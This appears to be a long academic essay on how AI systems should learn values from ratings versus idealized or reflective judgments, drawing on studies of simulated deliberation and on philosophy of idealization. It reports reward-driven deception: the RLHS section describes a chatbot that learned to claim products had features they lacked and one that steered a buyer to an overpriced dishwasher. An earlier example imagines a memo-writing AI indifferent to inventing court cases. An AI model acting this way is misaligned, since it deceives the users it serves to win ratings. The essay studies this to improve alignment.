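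With several judges, the partition depends on how the AI records their answers. Suppose Ana and Ben each score three outcomes from 1 to 5. Both give the first outcome a 3. Ana gives the second a 1 and the third a 5, and Ben does the reverse. The mean is 3 for every outcome, so a target that uses the mean puts all three in one cell. The distribution of scores, without names, separates the first outcome from the other two. A list of who gave which score separates all three.

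Each of these targets can be calculated from the next one, so by the condition above, each partition is at least as fine as the one before it. The finest partition is not necessarily the best. An impartial observer might want to merge the second and third outcomes, since they differ only in whether Ana or Ben is dissatisfied. But the mean does not show that anyone is dissatisfied.

Tolerances can reverse which partition is finer. Suppose the AI merges memos whose approval probabilities differ by at most 0.2. Memos with probabilities 0.1 and 0.3 now share a cell, as do those with 0.6 and 0.8, so the rating partition separates only convincing memos from unconvincing ones. The reflective partition, which has not changed, is now strictly finer.

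A tolerance does not always define a partition, because approximate similarity is not transitive, as *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out for a similar comparison. If the tolerance is 0.3, then 0.1 is close to 0.3 and 0.3 is close to 0.6, but 0.1 is not close to 0.6. *A Foundational Theory of Quantitative Abstraction* (Anwer, López-Rubio and colleagues, 2025) merges all states connected by a chain of small steps. That gives a unique partition, but here it would put all eight memos in one cell, even though their approval probabilities differ by as much as 0.7.

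The AI could instead require every pair of outcomes in a cell to be within the tolerance, but then the partition may not be unique. With a tolerance of 0.2 and probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the middle outcome can join either neighbour. Fixed intervals, such as 0 to 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.4, avoid this problem but separate 0.19 from 0.21.

Errors in the estimates add to the tolerance. If each estimated probability can be wrong by 0.05, and the AI merges outcomes whose estimates are at most 0.05 apart, the true probabilities can differ by 0.15. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes choosing the tolerance as a trade-off between a simpler description and the value an agent loses by acting on it. For four ways of grouping similar states, the thesis proves that the loss stays below a limit that depends on the tolerance. Those limits apply to rewards already in the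 agent's model. If the target is approval, they don't stop the AI from merging real and invented cited cases, because doing so loses no approval.

### Several admissible judges

An AI may have no good reason to choose one idealization procedure over others, because people can reach different conclusions when they learn the same facts in a different order, and equally impartial observers can disagree. If several procedures are admissible, the AI can keep every distinction that any of them makes, or only those they all make.

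Keeping only the shared distinctions can erase a preference that all the judges hold. The summing observer and the priority observer both prefer m₂, in which Ana and Ben each live 25 years, to m₄, in which each lives 16. But the summing observer merges m₂ with m₁, in which Ben gets all the medicine, and the priority observer merges m₁ with m₄. Because both mergers include m₁, the common coarsening puts all three outcomes in the same cell. An AI with that partition would be indifferent between 25 years each and 16 years each.

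To protect what the judges agree on, the AI needs the common refinement, which keeps every judge's score for each outcome. This refinement grows quickly as judges are added. Twenty judges who each call an outcome good or bad can divide the outcomes into as many as 2²⁰ cells, or about a million. Most of these distinctions may matter to only one judge.

Averaging the judges' scores gives fewer cells, but it requires weights and can create ties. If one judge gives two outcomes +1 and −1, and another gives them −1 and +1, both averages are 0. Because the judges disagree about which outcome is better, the AI would then ignore a difference that matters to both of them.

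A single fully informed judge can also make the partition almost as detailed as the world model. Suppose an outcome has 20 features, each either present or absent. If the judge adds up the values she assigns to the features present, and no two combinations have the same total, each of the 1,048,576 outcomes gets its own cell and the abstraction simplifies nothing. If she cared only about how many features were present, there would be 21 cells. If she gave only a firm verdict of good or bad, there would be at most two.

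The judge knows the same facts in all three cases. Full information lets her distinguish outcomes, but the number of cells depends on what she cares about and how she expresses it. Ordinary people's ratings can be finer than the verdicts of a judge who never hesitates, because an approval probability can take any value between 0 and 1.

An ideal observer who adds up everyone's welfare exactly would distinguish almost all states of the world, since nearly any change affects somebody a little. The statistician Leonard Savage required that a decision-maker's description of the world "leave no relevant aspect undescribed", as Mamou notes. If almost everything is relevant to the observer, the description has to contain almost everything. It could be made somewhat simpler only by allowing it to ignore small differences in total welfare.

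### Keeping distinctions until values are clearer

If designers do not yet know which distinctions matter, the AI could keep more of them than its present target requires and merge the unnecessary ones later. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a theorem that supports this policy under certain conditions. In their opening example, an arborist and a baker want the same rare orange. At first, each sees only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. Then they realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so one way of dividing the orange is better for both.

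The theorem is about a single agent who considers her best available act A more carefully and splits it into two more specific acts. She doesn't know in advance what utilities u₁ and u₂ she will give them. Let q be the probability, as she will see it after this refinement, that A would take the first form. The theorem has four conditions:

- Her present valuation of A equals the valuation she expects to have after refinement, so that U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂]. She can't already expect to find that A is better or worse than she thinks.
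- She thinks it possible that u₁ and u₂ will differ.
- Each form of A has a positive probability, and she can choose between the two afterward.
- Refinement costs nothing.

The agent then expects to do strictly better if she refines first. The larger of two numbers is never below their weighted average and is above it whenever they differ, so

E[max(u₁, u₂)] > U₀(A).

Suppose the AI's best act is to write a convincing memo, which it currently values at 0. Its client has not yet considered whether it matters if the cited cases are real. The AI thinks there is a 50% chance the client will decide it doesn't matter, in which case the memo is worth 0 with either real or invented cases. Otherwise, the memo is worth +1 with real cases and −1 with invented ones. If the memo is equally likely to cite real or invented cases, its average value is 0 whatever the client decides, as the first condition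 requires. But the AI can choose the better version once the client has decided, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

To gain this 0.5, the AI must still be able to tell real cases from invented ones when the client decides. It can't do this if it has kept only the rating cells. An AI that stores the full world model can redraw its cells later, so a coarse partition doesn't permanently damage its description of the world. But if it acts in the meantime, it gives both kinds of memo the same utility, and the slightest saving will decide which kind it writes. Keeping the distinction therefore helps only if the AI also postpones choices that depend on it, or at least avoids those it can't reverse.

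The third condition excludes many distinctions that matter. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic can't choose whether resistant bacteria will spread to a stranger. Learning how bad that would be may still change her decision to prescribe, but she might have made the same decision anyway, so a gain is no longer certain. *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement* (2013) analyses this kind of case, in which a decision-maker splits a state of the world and assesses the utilities again. Its example is a party with an expected utility of 0.62 outdoors and 0.61 indoors. These are so close that a small correction could change the choice, which makes further refinement more attractive.

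The theorem also measures the gain by the agent's utilities after refinement, and doesn't show that these are better than her old ones. London and Mohseni restrict their model to more precise versions of the agent's existing commitments, which they distinguish from experiences that transform her preferences. A client who realizes that she always wanted reliable advice fits the model. The model gives much weaker support for replacing her judgments with those of an impartial observer whose concerns she doesn't share.

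London and Mohseni show that when refinement also brings a loss, the agent should continue only while the expected gain from the next step is at least as large as that loss, provided that each step brings a smaller gain than the one before and the gains shrink toward zero. If three steps would bring gains of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.08, and each brings a loss of 0.1, the agent should take the first two, for a net gain of 0.5. An AI could apply a similar test to the distinctions it keeps. The distinction between real and made-up cases in a memo would pass easily, since it is easy to record and there is a good chance that it matters a great deal. Most of the million cells that twenty judges could produce would probably fail.

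## How well each target can be predicted

To use a partition, an AI must work out which cell an outcome belongs in, which requires predicting judgments that nobody has made yet. It learns to predict them from labels, which are people's judgments of outcomes they have already seen. Star ratings are plentiful, but considered judgments are hard to collect. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) points out that if someone needs five hours of fact-checking to find the errors in a video lecture, collecting millions of such evaluations is infeasible. An AI that should predict reflective judgments may therefore have to learn from either a few reflective judgments or many labels of the wrong kind, such as star ratings.

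### Many ratings or few considered judgments

A linear example shows when a few reflective judgments are more useful than many ratings. Suppose the AI describes each outcome w by 100 numbers. The average reflective judgment v(w), on a scale from 0 to 1, is a weighted sum of those numbers, and the average rating r(w) is a sum of the same numbers with different weights.

With enough ratings, the AI learns r(w) almost exactly. The instability of individual ratings only slows learning, because random variation averages out. But if the AI uses r(w) to predict reflective judgments, its mean squared error is the average of (r(w) − v(w))², which more ratings can't reduce. If this average is 0.04, the typical gap between r(w) and v(w) is 0.2.

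Now suppose the AI learns from n reflective labels instead. Each label differs from v(w) by a random amount with variance σ². If the AI fits p weights by least squares, the standard method for such problems, its expected squared error is roughly

σ²p / n.

Let σ² be 0.25, the variance of a yes-or-no verdict when both answers are equally likely. With 100 weights, the error is 25/n, which matches the ratings' error of 0.04 when n = 625. With 250 labels the error is 0.1, so the AI would do better with ratings. With 2,500 labels it is 0.01, a quarter of the error with ratings. At five hours per label, reaching break-even takes 3,125 hours of work. The formula slightly underestimates the error when n is not much larger than p. If the 100 numbers follow a normal distribution, the exact error is σ²p/(n − p − 1), and break-even rises to 726 labels.

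The AI can also combine the two kinds of label by starting from the ratings and learning only how reflection changes them. If the difference v(w) − r(w) depends on ten of the 100 numbers, and the AI knows which ten, the error falls to about 2.5/n, and 63 labels are enough to beat the ratings alone. This would help if reflection mostly removed a few simple biases, such as a preference for long answers, but not if it changed people's judgments in ways as complicated as the judgments themselves.

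All of this measures error against reflective judgments, a standard that defenders of actual ratings would not accept. They would say that the model trained on plentiful ratings has almost no error, and that the model trained on considered judgments would still have an error of 0.04 however many of them it learned from.

The calculation also assumes that the labels are reflective judgments, although nobody has full information or unlimited time. Suppose the labels record what people think after an hour, which differs from their fully informed view by 0.02 in average squared error. The AI's total error is then 0.02 + 25/n, and break-even rises to 1,250 labels. If the difference is 0.04 or more, no number of these labels will make the AI as accurate as the ratings do, and the ratings cost almost nothing.

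### Predicting slow judgments from fast ones

Evans and colleagues tried to build a dataset for the combined approach, with many fast judgments and a few slow ones. In one task, people made Fermi comparisons, which call for rough estimation, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. In the other, they judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and could search the web. In both tasks, they answered with a probability.

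Each person answered each question three times. For Fermi comparisons, they had 15 seconds for a fast answer, another 60 seconds to revise it, and 180 more for the slow answer. For political statements, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Evans and colleagues collected 18,577 judgments of 2,379 Fermi comparisons from 619 people, and 7,974 judgments of 1,769 political statements from 594 people.

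They then tested how well several methods predicted held-out slow judgments. To simulate a shortage of slow judgments, they also hid most of those in the training data, leaving them for only about 3% of person-question pairs. The numbers below are average squared errors, so lower is better.

| Prediction of the slow judgment | Political statements | Fermi comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on people's judgments, with all slow labels | 0.123 | 0.098 |
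| The same regression, with about 3% of slow labels | 0.127 | 0.114 |
| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Complete confidence in the correct answer | 0.242 | 0.216 |
| People's average answer, given what the correct answer is | 0.112 | 0.111 |

Removing nearly all the slow labels made predictions only slightly worse, but Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor test of the combined approach. The fast and slow judgments were so similar that a method could do well without learning what reflection changes. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer in each task, which made real differences between people hard to tell from noise. The dataset also had too few questions for the language models of 2018 to learn to predict from a question's wording whether people would find it hard.

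The regression in the table used neither the question's wording nor who was answering. It pooled everyone's judgments of the same question, so it can't make predictions for a question that nobody has answered. An AI that has just replaced its world model needs predictions for such questions. Current language models could use the wording far better than those of 2018, but these results can't show how much better.

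The most surprising result is that predicting the truth did much worse than always predicting 50%. The reason is that people were usually unsure. Suppose someone gives probability h to the correct answer. A prediction of complete confidence misses her judgment by 1 − h, and a prediction of 50% misses it by h − 0.5. The difference between the squared errors is

(1 − h)² − (h − 0.5)² = 0.75 − h.

Predicting the truth therefore does better only if people give the correct answer an average probability above 0.75. The errors in the table imply averages of about 0.645 for political statements and 0.672 for Fermi comparisons.

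The same numbers measure how accurate people were, because the distance from a judgment to the truth is the same as the distance from the truth to the judgment. After up to eight minutes with a search engine, people's squared error on political statements was 0.242, measured against professional fact-checkers' verdicts. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Squared error gives heavy weight to confident mistakes, but people were still far from omniscient.

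An AI would have had to learn to reproduce people's doubts and mistakes to pass this test, so one that predicted an omniscient judge would have failed. Accuracy in predicting brief reflection is therefore poor evidence of accuracy in predicting an ideal observer. Knowing the correct answer did improve predictions that also accounted for how far people fall short of it, as the last row of the table shows.

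Both tasks have correct answers, but many value judgments may not. Evans and colleagues also asked researchers how useful particular machine-learning papers were for their own work. This is closer to a value judgment, but too few volunteers took part.

### Simulating people who think it over

An AI could try to avoid the shortage of labels by simulating reflection. A language model can play the part of a particular person, read a briefing, argue with other simulated people and then give a verdict. To check that verdict, researchers need real people who have gone through a similar process.

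Deliberative polls record what actual people think after learning about an issue and arguing about it. The organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The participants are still far from fully informed when they take the second survey.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as a standard for how AI should influence opinion. In its experiment, 4,088 Americans talked to a chatbot, most about policy proposals and a control group about travel. Across 65 proposals, the average shifts in opinion after the policy conversations correlated with the shifts in four earlier deliberative polls, while the control group's shifts did not. But the polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, by 0.31 points on an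 eleven-point scale, and the chatbot conversations did not. The experiment shows that a deliberative poll can serve as a check on AI's influence, but because it measured the opinions of real people, it does not show that an AI can predict a poll's results.

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) used five language models to simulate participants in America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll, based on their profiles. They surveyed the simulated participants before and after a balanced policy briefing. On five questions about supporters of the other party, the real participants had become 0.21 points less hostile on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-5.1's simulated participants became 0.50 points more hostile. Those of three other models became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the real participants, and DeepSeek V3's barely changed.

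Part of the shift in attitudes was not caused by the information in the briefing. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess, the people simulated by GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash still became less hostile toward the other party, by 0.75 points. The comparison with humans is not exact, since the real participants had also met and talked, but that difference can't explain why unrelated articles reduced the simulated people's hostility.

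In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) separated what people think at the start from how discussion changes it, both of which such a simulation has to get right. They built 640 simulated Koreans with varied ages, education and regions, and asked them eight policy questions from national surveys. The share of simulated people who chose a given answer differed from the real share by 23 to 31 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

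The simulations also often got the differences between demographic groups wrong. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons between pairs of groups to see which group favoured a position more. Their main model, GPT-6-sol, matched the survey in 49 comparisons, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in the other 10. The average gap was 41 points when the model had no character to play and 30 when it was given a person's sex, age, education and region. Adding a life story did not reduce the gap further; it was 31 points.

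Jang and colleagues simulated three-round discussions among six people. The participants exchanged reasons, replied to one another, and often changed sides. As a control, the researchers reran the discussions with each participant seeing only its own earlier statements. In five of the six models, the average final positions were nearly the same as in the original discussions, so most of the apparent persuasion occurred even when participants saw no one else's arguments.

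The hardest test used a real decision from 2017, when a panel of South Koreans deliberated on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang and colleagues used real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party to create 498 simulated people, who read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six. The table gives the percentage who wanted to resume construction, among those who chose a side.

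| | Before information | After materials | After discussion | Control without others' arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

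All six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction, while the real panel favoured resuming it. The closest simulation missed the panel's final share by ten points. Repeating the first survey's result would have missed it by about two, because the overall balance hardly changed even though the undecided share of the panel fell from about 36% to 3%.

When asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction, so they did not fail for lack of that knowledge. They seem to have failed partly because of how they respond to arguments. Jang and colleagues showed each simulated person the same argument against its current position, with different labels. With GPT-6-sol, 93% of the simulated people changed sides when the label presented the argument as their own earlier statement, 34% when it presented the argument as an expert's, and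 18% when it presented it as another participant's.

The simulated debate was much more limited than the real one, which lasted three days and included expert presentations and moderators. The models also ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. A better simulation might predict people's conclusions more accurately, but these results give no evidence that adding discussion improves a poor initial prediction.

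Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used records of 100 human groups that had worked on the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each simulated participant began with the answer a real participant had given before the discussion, so the study mainly tested what happened next.

The simulated groups reached full agreement far more often than the human groups did. In the 45 groups where every human had spoken, 51.1% of the human groups ended in full agreement. With the same language model, the simulated rate was 85.2% in ordinary chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode, an excess of 34.1 and 44.4 points. In a comparison of 98 groups that used the answers people submitted, the excess was 34.0 and 43.9 points. It was larger when Shao counted silent participants by their last recorded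 answer, but much of that difference came from the humans' silence.

Agreement did not indicate accuracy either. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with neutral words, nearly every group in reasoning mode agreed, and 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. In chat mode, letting participants see one another's messages raised full agreement from 31% to 87%. Communication made no such difference in the study by Jang and colleagues.

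False consensus would distort a partition the same way a majority verdict does. If simulated discussions almost always end in unanimous approval, an outcome that 60% of real people would approve of after discussion falls in the same cell as one that 90% would approve of.

A fixed correction for excess agreement may not work. Shao compared simulated participants with 20 students who discussed the ethics of AI in hiring and found the opposite error, that the simulated participants changed their opinions less readily than the students did. The comparison covered only five groups, too few to establish a pattern, but questions of value are more like this discussion than like a logic puzzle. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that AI stand-ins revise their views differently from people. Reading a debate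 between two AIs raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while AI judges in most settings made no comparable gain.

These studies mostly tested models instructed to play a person. None trained a model on large numbers of real judgments from before and after deliberation, an approach the linear example supports. Such training might remove many of the errors, but it needs the expensive labels that simulation was supposed to replace.

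### Showing people what happened

The hindsight feedback in *RLHS* is a less demanding kind of idealization, which adds only the result of a choice to what evaluators know. An AI can simulate the result, so evaluators don't have to wait for it or suffer the consequences.

Without hindsight, a customer who rates a shopping chatbot has to guess how her purchase will turn out, and the chatbot's own words influence her guess. Let s be the true state of the world, including what the product can do, and let U(s) be how well her decision turns out in that state. Her immediate rating reflects

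E[U(s)], with s drawn from her beliefs after the conversation.

Hindsight feedback replaces this with

E[U(s)], with s drawn from the AI's world model.

The chatbot can raise the first quantity by making her too optimistic, but this doesn't raise the second if the simulation leaves out what the chatbot told her. A lie can still change what she buys, but the simulated result shows her what she bought. Even if the world model is inaccurate, the chatbot has no reason to lie, because the lie doesn't affect the simulated facts.

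In the main experiment, a simulated customer wants a product with a certain feature and can learn about it only by asking the chatbot. Her utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a product without the feature. If the product has the feature, her utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid. For example, if two televisions have the resolution she needs, at $1,438 and $1,860, the cheaper one gives a utility of 1 and the more expensive one gives 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77.

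The researchers trained small Llama models on 10,000 comparisons for each task, using a larger Llama model as both customer and judge. One model trained on immediate feedback reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customers' average utility fell to −0.71 because the chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the judge had information on whether the chosen product met the requirement, the rating was 0.41, but the utility was +0.18. With a smaller and less accurate world model, the utility was still +0.12.

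The error of 0.04 in the linear example is an average over outcomes like those in the data. As with the invented court cases, an AI that maximizes ratings changes which outcomes occur, so the error on the outcomes it brings about can be far larger.

The gains also appeared in a study with 200 human participants. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants rated their chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then return the product.

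| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

An AI that predicted only the earlier rating would score the two chatbots almost equally. The later rating clearly distinguishes them and is easy to collect.

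The researchers also checked their simulated judge against people. In ten scenarios with 30 participants each, its shop preference matched the majority's every time, and its purchases matched people's in 95% of cases. These results are much better than those of the simulated deliberations, but the task was also much easier because the researchers told each customer what she needed. The judge only had to apply a stated goal to a known result, not predict how a person's values might change.

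Feedback given in hindsight can also miss important information. In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight told her that only the $950 model was suitable, and she bought it. She would later learn only about the dishwasher she had bought, so she would have no reason to complain. This kind of feedback puts a fair purchase and an overpriced one in the same cell. *RLHS* also describes a version in which the evaluator sees everything about all the options, which would separate the two purchases.

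How long to wait is a further choice. *RLHS* proves that after N steps of hindsight, the estimated difference in utility between two policies is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step, and γ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of each later step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9 per day, the limit is about 3.1 after ten days and 0.05 after fifty. But it shrinks only because distant events count for so little. At that rate, a harm on day fifty has about half a percent of the weight of the same harm today. If designers think that late harms matter as much as early ones, the theorem does not tell them when they can stop waiting.

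Real hindsight is harder to collect than the simulated kind. In the two-week study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, a browser extension asked people to rate a chatbot conversation again when an email on the same subject arrived. Only 71 of the 182 recorded conversations received a second rating. One person revised her view of an answer about a workplace policy after she confidently repeated it to colleagues and one of them told her the policy no longer existed. The only statistically significant change between first and second ratings was a fall in trust.

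Second ratings gathered this way also systematically miss certain outcomes. The patient in the antibiotic example would probably get an email about her rash if she wrote to her doctor, but nobody would write to her about the stranger in hospital. A simulation could show her the stranger, if its designers thought to include that outcome. The AI would then be relying on its own world model for the claim that the infection had spread, and the patient's rating could not reveal whether that claim was true.

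### What anyone can check

For actual ratings, a test can cover the whole target, and designers can repeat it whenever the AI meets a new kind of outcome.

Researchers can test predictions of reflective judgments only for the early stages of reflection. They can compare predictions with what people say after eight minutes of research, after learning how a purchase turned out, or after three days of deliberation. They can also test extrapolation, for example by giving an AI people's judgments from the first day and having it predict those from the third. A method that kept succeeding as the periods grew longer would deserve some trust. But two methods can agree for every period tested and still disagree about what a person would conclude with full information, whatever that includes.

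Even the early stages are hard to check for a particular person. A patient who has visited the stranger in hospital can't go back and read the statistics first. Researchers can give different people the facts in different orders and compare the group averages, but they never see what one patient would conclude under both orders. If the target is her own reflective judgment, they can't directly measure how the order affects it.

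There are no labels for an ideal observer's judgments, because no omniscient and impartial judge exists to supply them. In the linear example n would be zero, so the error formula would be undefined. Designers could use well-informed people with no stake in the outcome as substitutes, but the labels would record what those people think, and nobody could measure how far their judgments differ from the observer's. Longer reflection, by contrast, gives at least some idea of how far a quick judgment differs from a slower one. If a substitute gave an unwelcome verdict, a critic could always say that the substitute had missed a fact or was secretly biased.

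Some parts of an ideal observer's verdict can still be tested. Her factual beliefs are true by definition, so the AI can check its predictions of them against the facts, as Evans and colleagues did with the fact-checkers' verdicts. If designers also give her a formula for weighing those facts, the AI can calculate her verdict from them. To predict the summing observer's score for Ana and Ben, the AI only has to predict how many years each will live, which anyone can later count. The same count gives the priority observer's score, but it can't show which of the two observers the AI should have been predicting.

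## Whether idealization assumes the values it is meant to find

If designers give an ideal observer a formula for weighing facts, an AI can calculate her verdicts, but those verdicts reflect the designers' values. Designers can also impose their values on an informed version of the patient. She starts with the patient's values, but they decide how to inform and improve her, and they may choose whatever makes her agree with them. For example, they might require her to be empathetic only because she would otherwise ignore the stranger in hospital.

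### Enoch's watch

David Enoch raised a general form of this worry in a 2005 paper, *Why Idealize?* Someone who uses a watch to tell the time has reason to replace a low battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a low battery can make the watch wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, the watch would be right even with a low battery, and she wouldn't have that reason to replace the battery.

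Enoch criticizes theories on which people's responses make things valuable. Subjectivists about well-being, such as Brandt and Railton, hold that a person's informed desires make things good for her. They can't defend the need for information by saying that informed people are better at detecting what is good for them, because on their view nothing is good for a person independently of her informed desires.

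Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, goes through three other defences that Enoch considered:

- Informed desires match people's convictions about what is good better than actual desires do. Enoch replied that philosophers could construct many theories that match, so a theory needs some further support.
- People already trust a judgment more when they know the options well. Enoch thought they do so because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that value is independent of their judgments.
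- Subjectivists can admit that ordinary thinking treats value as independent, and propose a revised concept to replace it. Enoch conceded that his objection doesn't reach theories of this kind.

A designer who treats idealized judgments only as a guide to value can use the watch argument. But she then has to accept that value exists independently of those judgments, and she needs another way to learn about it to show that a change made the judge more reliable.

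### Sobel's reply

Sobel thinks Enoch overlooked the best reason to idealize, which is that an informed person knows what she is choosing. He compares this to testing which ice cream someone likes best. The testers can clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order. They need no opinion about which flavour she ought to like, and can run the test without knowing which flavour is which. They assume there is a fact about how each flavour tastes to her, but this isn't a fact about value.

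Similarly, full information lets a person accurately predict what an option would be like. If she wants something only because she is mistaken about what it is like, in one sense she doesn't want that thing at all. A subjectivist therefore has a reason to favour informed desires without first deciding what is good for her. Sobel adds that someone who wanted to rig the result would be unlikely to choose this procedure, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

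He also denies that subjectivists should start from actual desires and have to justify departing from them. Subjectivists want a person's good to be something she wouldn't find alien, and people rarely feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. For example, visitors to a town happily ask the locals where to eat, although the answer may change what they want.

In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch did not accept this defence. He again pointed out that philosophers who base value on people's responses rarely count all actual responses, and instead privilege some.

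Sobel has the stronger argument about accurate information, although someone can still ask why an accurate desire should have more authority than an inaccurate one. If people benefit from getting what they want, a theory has to specify what they want, and the real option is a better candidate than an imaginary one.

However, Sobel's defence covers only accuracy. The ice-cream test doesn't require the taster to be kind, calm or consistent. The patient could know exactly what the stranger's month in hospital was like and still not care. If designers require her to have empathy, they need another justification, and Enoch's question applies again. Sobel also accepts that his defence doesn't support an idealization that can't deliver the forecast, and he had doubted that one judge could know what every life is like.

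Jurjako (2026) defends idealization more broadly in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, arguing that it lets people be wrong about their reasons. He compares reasons with colours. Perhaps "green" means what an ordinary viewer would judge to be green in normal light. Colour would then depend on viewers, but someone who looked at lettuce under a red lamp could still get its colour wrong. The philosopher Attila Tanyi objects that people could revise their idea of colour without losing much, whereas reasons might lose their authority if they turned out to depend on us. Jurjako replies that reasons would keep the authority of rationality, by which he means little more than pursuing one's aims effectively.

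The analogy explains why a person can be mistaken about what she has reason to do. It doesn't show which idealization procedure to use, because almost any of them would allow for such mistakes. For example, if designers idealized people by making them more ruthless, an ordinary person's kindness would count as a mistake.

### Choosing a procedure

Designers could choose the procedure without consulting the person's attitudes, use the attitudes she has now, or use those she would have after idealization.

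Giving her every fact is the most plausible idealization procedure that doesn't depend on her attitudes. But suppose she wants to be both loyal to her doctor and fair to the stranger. She can learn from the facts what loyalty and fairness would lead to, but not how much each is worth. Designers can try to resolve the conflict by adding a calm mood, a vote among several versions of her, or a preference for simple principles. Each addition can change the answer, so each contains a hidden value judgment. Unlike simple scientific theories, simple principles about loyalty have no record of successful predictions to justify preferring them.

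Designers could instead ask her which procedure she trusts. She may be undecided, or her answer may change from day to day. Even if her answer is firm, designers would be treating it as infallible, because it would decide which of her other judgments survive and nothing could overrule it. Suppose she says that her judgments should all follow from a few general principles, and then learns that those principles would require her to stop favouring her own children. She might reasonably conclude that she had chosen the wrong procedure. An AI that had already fixed the procedure would instead remove her attachment to her children, and it isn't clear why her preference about procedures should take priority.

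Designers could appeal to her idealized attitudes and say that she chose badly and would choose differently if she knew more. This is circular, because they need a procedure to find out which procedure her idealized self would choose. They could instead accept any procedure that the resulting judge approves of, but that test is too easy to pass. Brainwashing would pass if it left her grateful for it. Shemmer's religious convert and his unconverted counterpart would each approve of his own path, and twenty procedures could produce twenty judges who each approved of the one that produced them.

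Having a panel of informed selves check each step only postpones the problem, because the panel needs rules too. A larger panel might find fault with those rules, and there is no obvious place to stop.

The choice of idealization procedure would matter less if different procedures led to the same judgments. They might, but nobody has run enough of them to know. Brainwashing can produce almost any judgment, so a claim of convergence can only cover some procedures. If designers exclude procedures because they dislike the results, they create the agreement themselves.

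Partial agreement among idealization procedures could still give the AI some firm prohibitions, and a person may have reason to trust any of her possible informed selves more than her present self. But even complete agreement wouldn't force her to defer to them. If she learned that every sensible procedure would make her cruel, she could refuse to follow her idealized self's advice.

### The same choices from opposite values

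*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an AI can't learn from behaviour alone which of a person's judgments are errors. The paper describes a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into choices and includes all her biases. The AI sees only the choices. For any choices and any reward function, some planner would produce those choices from that reward function. The proof is trivial, because one possible planner produces those choices no matter what the person wants.

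Suppose a patient chooses between an antibiotic (A) and rest (B) every time she has a cold, and takes the antibiotic nine times in ten. Let d be how much more she wants A than B. Let β measure how well she acts on her wants, with a negative β for someone who tends to pick what she wants less. In a common model of imperfect choice,

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)).

P(A) is 0.9 whether she wants A (d = 1) and chooses well (β = 2.2) or wants B (d = −1) and chooses badly (β = −2.2), because βd is 2.2 in both cases. The AI therefore couldn't tell these explanations apart even after a thousand more colds.

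The AI's conclusion therefore depends on what it assumed beforehand. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities that she wants A and that she wants B, and a 95% probability that she chooses well. After it learns her choices, the probability that she wants A is

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95.

Now suppose the designers know that antibiotics don't cure colds. They give a 90% probability to her wanting rest, and only an 80% probability to her choosing well. The same choices then give

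0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31,

so the AI concludes that she is probably making a mistake. That may well be correct, but the AI didn't learn it from her choices.

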